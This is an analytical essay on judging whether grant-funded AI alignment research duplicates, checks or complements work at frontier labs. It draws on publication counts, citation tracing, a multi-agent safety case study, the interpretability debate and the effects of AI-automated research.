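Grant databases can show which other funders support a project, but not whether a company is already doing the same research with its own staff. The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all do alignment research, so an estimate of what would have happened without a grant has to include what these companies would have done.

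Suppose a university team uses a grant to develop a way of detecting deceptive models and publishes it in January 2027. If a frontier lab would have published the same method in July, the grant accelerated the work by six months. If no company would ever have looked for it, and nobody else would have either, the method is new. The evaluator can't be sure which is true, but can weigh the possibilities. With a 60% chance that a company would have published the method six months later, and a 40% chance that nobody would have found it within two years, the field can expect to gain

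0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 24 = 13.2 months

of use during those two years.

A company might also have found the method and kept it private. The grant would then add little to what that company knows, but everyone else would gain a method they would otherwise lack. If the company instead reads the university's paper and drops its own project, the grant's effect depends, as with funder substitution, on what the company's researchers do with the freed time.

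No published study seems to have compared funded alignment projects with what companies were doing at the time. The evidence below comes from AI research, but most of it is counts of published papers.

### Duplicates, checks, complements and inputs

Two projects on the same subject can be related in several ways.

| Relation to company work | Invented example | What the grant adds |
|---|---|---|
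| Duplication | A university and a company separately build the same lie detector for AI models | Any time by which the university was first |
| Useful replication | A university repeats a company's safety test and finds that the questions were too easy | A check on the company's result |
| Complement | An economist studies how AI agents bargain, which no company plans to do | The whole study |
| Direct input | A company uses a university's method to train its next model | The improvement over what the company would have used instead |

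Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) warned in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that funders who ignore companies' plans may waste money on duplicate research. But they made an exception for safety evaluations, which test whether a model is dangerous. They thought governments and philanthropists should support this research however much of it companies do, because a company has an incentive to design tests that its own models will pass.

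### What universities and companies publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly by searching titles and abstracts in the research database OpenAlex for terms such as "language model". They added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites because OpenAlex had none from Anthropic.

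To find the safety and reliability papers, Strauss and colleagues searched the collection for words such as "alignment", "bias" and "testing", which roughly halved it. They then used a language model to remove about two-thirds of the remaining papers and sort the 1,178 that were left into eight categories. They used fractional counting, which divides credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

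| Papers, divided by authorship | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | 438 | 255 |
| Other generative AI | 3,140 | 1,272 |
| Total | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Safety share | 12% | 17% |

Strauss and colleagues label the 3,140 and 1,272 papers "All Generative AI", which would make the safety shares 14% and 20%. That label seems to be a mistake, because adding the safety papers to those figures gives exactly the totals they report elsewhere. The true shares are therefore 12% and 17%.

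Because some research is unpublished, safety's true share of the companies' research could be higher or lower than its share of their publications. If companies published 80% of their safety research and 40% of everything else, safety would make up 9% of their research. If they published 40% of their safety research and 80% of the rest, it would make up 29%. Companies have reasons to hold back both kinds, since a method that makes models more capable could help a competitor, and details of a defence against misuse could help an attacker. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a press report that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons.

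The risk of duplication depends more on the number of unpublished safety projects than on their share. In the two scenarios, companies would have about 64 or 383 papers' worth of unpublished safety research, and a grant could duplicate any of it without an evaluator noticing.

The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, two of the eight categories. They published much less on harms from AI products in use. For example, the universities published 53 papers on misinformation, while the companies published 8. A grant for misinformation research is therefore less likely to duplicate published company work than a grant for alignment research. But the alignment category covers everything from making chatbots helpful to stopping them from deceiving people, so two papers in it may have little in common.

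Delaney and colleagues used narrower categories in their earlier count of 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. About 39% were on improving human feedback and 24% on mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team estimated that the count had left out about half of the company's papers on mechanistic interpretability. He was commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study. One of the study's authors replied that they had included only papers that had certain keywords in the title or were linked on a company's website.

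### More recent counts and joint papers

The journal version of the comparison, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), uses the same papers, so it also stops in March 2025. A more recent count, the forum post *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers every paper accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

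Google DeepMind had an author on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies were involved in at most about a tenth of the total. Most of the recent growth came from researchers with no link to the safety organisations and funders that the post tracked. In published research, at least, a grantee may therefore be more likely to duplicate work from another university than from a frontier lab.

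Joint papers make it harder to separate company research from outside research. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers, and other organisations led the rest. The 42 may be too low because the rules for deciding who led a paper favoured non-companies. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between universities and the companies they studied, but they looked at only six universities.

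When a grant-funded student and a company employee write a paper together, the evaluator has to ask both of them what would have happened without the grant, because dividing the paper by authorship doesn't show this. If the employee suggested the project and the grant paid the student to carry it out, the company might otherwise have given the work to its own staff. If the student had the idea and the employee only advised, the project might never have happened without the grant.

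### Testing for duplication

An evaluator can compare a funded project with company work in four steps.

1. Match topics. Find company papers on the same subject, and ask specialists whether either project would have answered the other's question.
2. Compare the dates of the first results. A company may have had its result long before it published, so the evaluator should ask for dated drafts or code.
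3. Follow citations in both directions. If the company's later papers rely on the grantee's method, the grant was an input to company work. If the grantee builds on the company's papers, the project may be an extension of them. If neither cites the other, they may have duplicated each other's work.
4. Ask the company's researchers what they used, what they had planned and whether the grantee's results changed those plans. This is the only step that can reveal unpublished projects.

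Multi-agent safety, the study of risks from AI systems interacting with one another, has enough public history to check for duplication. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 with more than $10m, gave the University of Toronto a grant in this area. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the project as a study of how sanctioning emerges and regulates groups of language models.

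The topic overlaps with earlier company work. According to Delaney and colleagues, DeepMind published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate, in 2021 and updated it in 2023. Its employees also contributed to research on norms, which groups often enforce through sanctions. But Melting Pot tests agents in simple simulated games, and those results may not hold for language models.

DeepMind had published on this line of research at least two years before the grant, so the grant did not start it. The dates do not show whether the company would have gone on to study sanctions among language models.

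Tracing citations for this project would mean checking whether the Toronto papers build on Melting Pot and whether Google DeepMind's later papers use the Toronto results. In multi-agent safety more broadly, some influence has clearly run from the company to outside researchers. In June 2026 Google DeepMind and four partners offered up to $10m for research on the subject. A notice from the Israeli university Technion, *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), names three papers that inspired the call, and the first is Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety".

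Only the company's researchers could say whether they had planned a similar study. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes the company's focus over the past decade as making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. That suggests it had no large programme on groups of models, although a funder launching a call has a reason to present its subject as neglected. Based on the public evidence, the Toronto project seems more likely to complement company research than to duplicate it.

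Forecasts of company research can quickly go out of date. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to study multi-agent safety, partly because it is hard to blame any one company when several systems fail together. They also noted that companies deploying AI agents would want those agents to cooperate well. Two years later, Google DeepMind had written a paper on the subject and was helping to fund more research.

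### The dispute over interpretability

People also disagree about whether AI companies would have taken up interpretability without the AI safety community. Sceptics think they would have, because customers don't want to depend on a system that nobody can explain. Delaney and colleagues add that a company that understands its models can improve them more easily and will be better placed if governments require AI decisions to be explainable. But companies may worry that progress in interpretability would encourage such rules.

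The opposing view is that the safety community made this research start earlier and grow faster. Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and did much to found the field, attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and later co-founded Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues found that Anthropic wrote most of the company papers on the subject, and they suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's values and history more than incentives that all AI companies share. Conmy's correction weakens that argument, because Google DeepMind had published more papers than they counted.

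Olah's career offers some support to both sides, since he was working at Google in 2015. The two views are also compatible, because companies might have taken up interpretability eventually for commercial reasons but done so several years sooner because of the safety community. In that case, much of the early research would have happened anyway, but later. The commercial argument is less convincing for research on whether a model is hiding its goals, which few customers ask about.

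An evaluator could compare Anthropic with companies that sell similar products but have weaker ties to the safety community, such as Meta and Microsoft. If those companies took up interpretability as early as Anthropic and on as large a scale for their size, commercial reasons would probably be enough to explain it. If they started years later, the community's influence would look more important, though they might also have been copying Anthropic.

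Neither result would show what grants achieved. The safety community includes company founders and employees, so it could have made interpretability research happen years earlier without funding calls contributing much. Universities can do a lot of interpretability research without access to the largest models. This makes the subject suitable for academic grants, but also makes it easier for a grantee and a company to run the same experiment.

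### Why companies fund outside research

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services support the Alignment Project, according to UK AISI. One could take this as evidence against duplication, because companies know their own unpublished plans and have little reason to pay outsiders for research they are already doing.

OpenAI's stated reasons fit this view. It says frontier labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of useful research. It also wants outsiders to explore ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. The technology news site DIGIT quoted Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, as saying that the company's support "complements our internal alignment work".

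A sceptic could reply that the support cost OpenAI little and improves its reputation whether or not the projects overlap with its own. OpenAI gave $7.5m, less than 0.001% of the $850bn valuation that DIGIT said it was close to reaching. OpenAI also says it had no influence on which projects won. That protects the grantees' independence, but it means OpenAI could not have removed projects that duplicated its work.

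A company might welcome some overlap. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, so if a grantee develops something OpenAI would otherwise have developed itself, the other backers, including the British government, will have paid most of the cost.

The companies' support is therefore weak evidence that the projects aren't duplicates. The funder could get better evidence by asking each company, in confidence and before the awards, which of the 101 shortlisted proposals it expected to pursue itself within two years, and later comparing the answers with what the company published. If a company marked ten proposals and later published similar research on eight of them, but on only two of the other 91, its answers would be a useful guide in future rounds. Some companies might refuse because their answers would reveal their plans.

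### When companies automate their research

AI does a growing share of the research inside frontier labs, so a company may reach a result much sooner than anyone expected when the grant began. If a grantee needs 24 months for a project that would take a company 30, the grant should bring the result forward by six months. But if AI doubles the company's speed after the first six months, the company will finish its remaining 24 months of work in 12 and have the result at month 18, six months before the grantee.

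If AI doubled the grantee's speed too, she would finish at month 15 and still be three months ahead. But companies can use their own models before releasing them, and they usually have more computing power. Resolution plans to use its Coefficient Giving grant to put alignment research on a "(closer to) even footing" with the frontier labs. That should help outside researchers keep up, but it will also let them run more of the experiments companies are already running.

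Automation could also lead companies to study subjects they now neglect for lack of staff. Some research that looks new when a funder approves it may then turn out to be work that companies would have done later anyway. When a grant starts, the evaluator should therefore record what research companies seem likely to do, and revise that forecast when the grant ends. This problem affects independent checks of companies' own safety tests less, because a company can't independently check itself, however fast it works.
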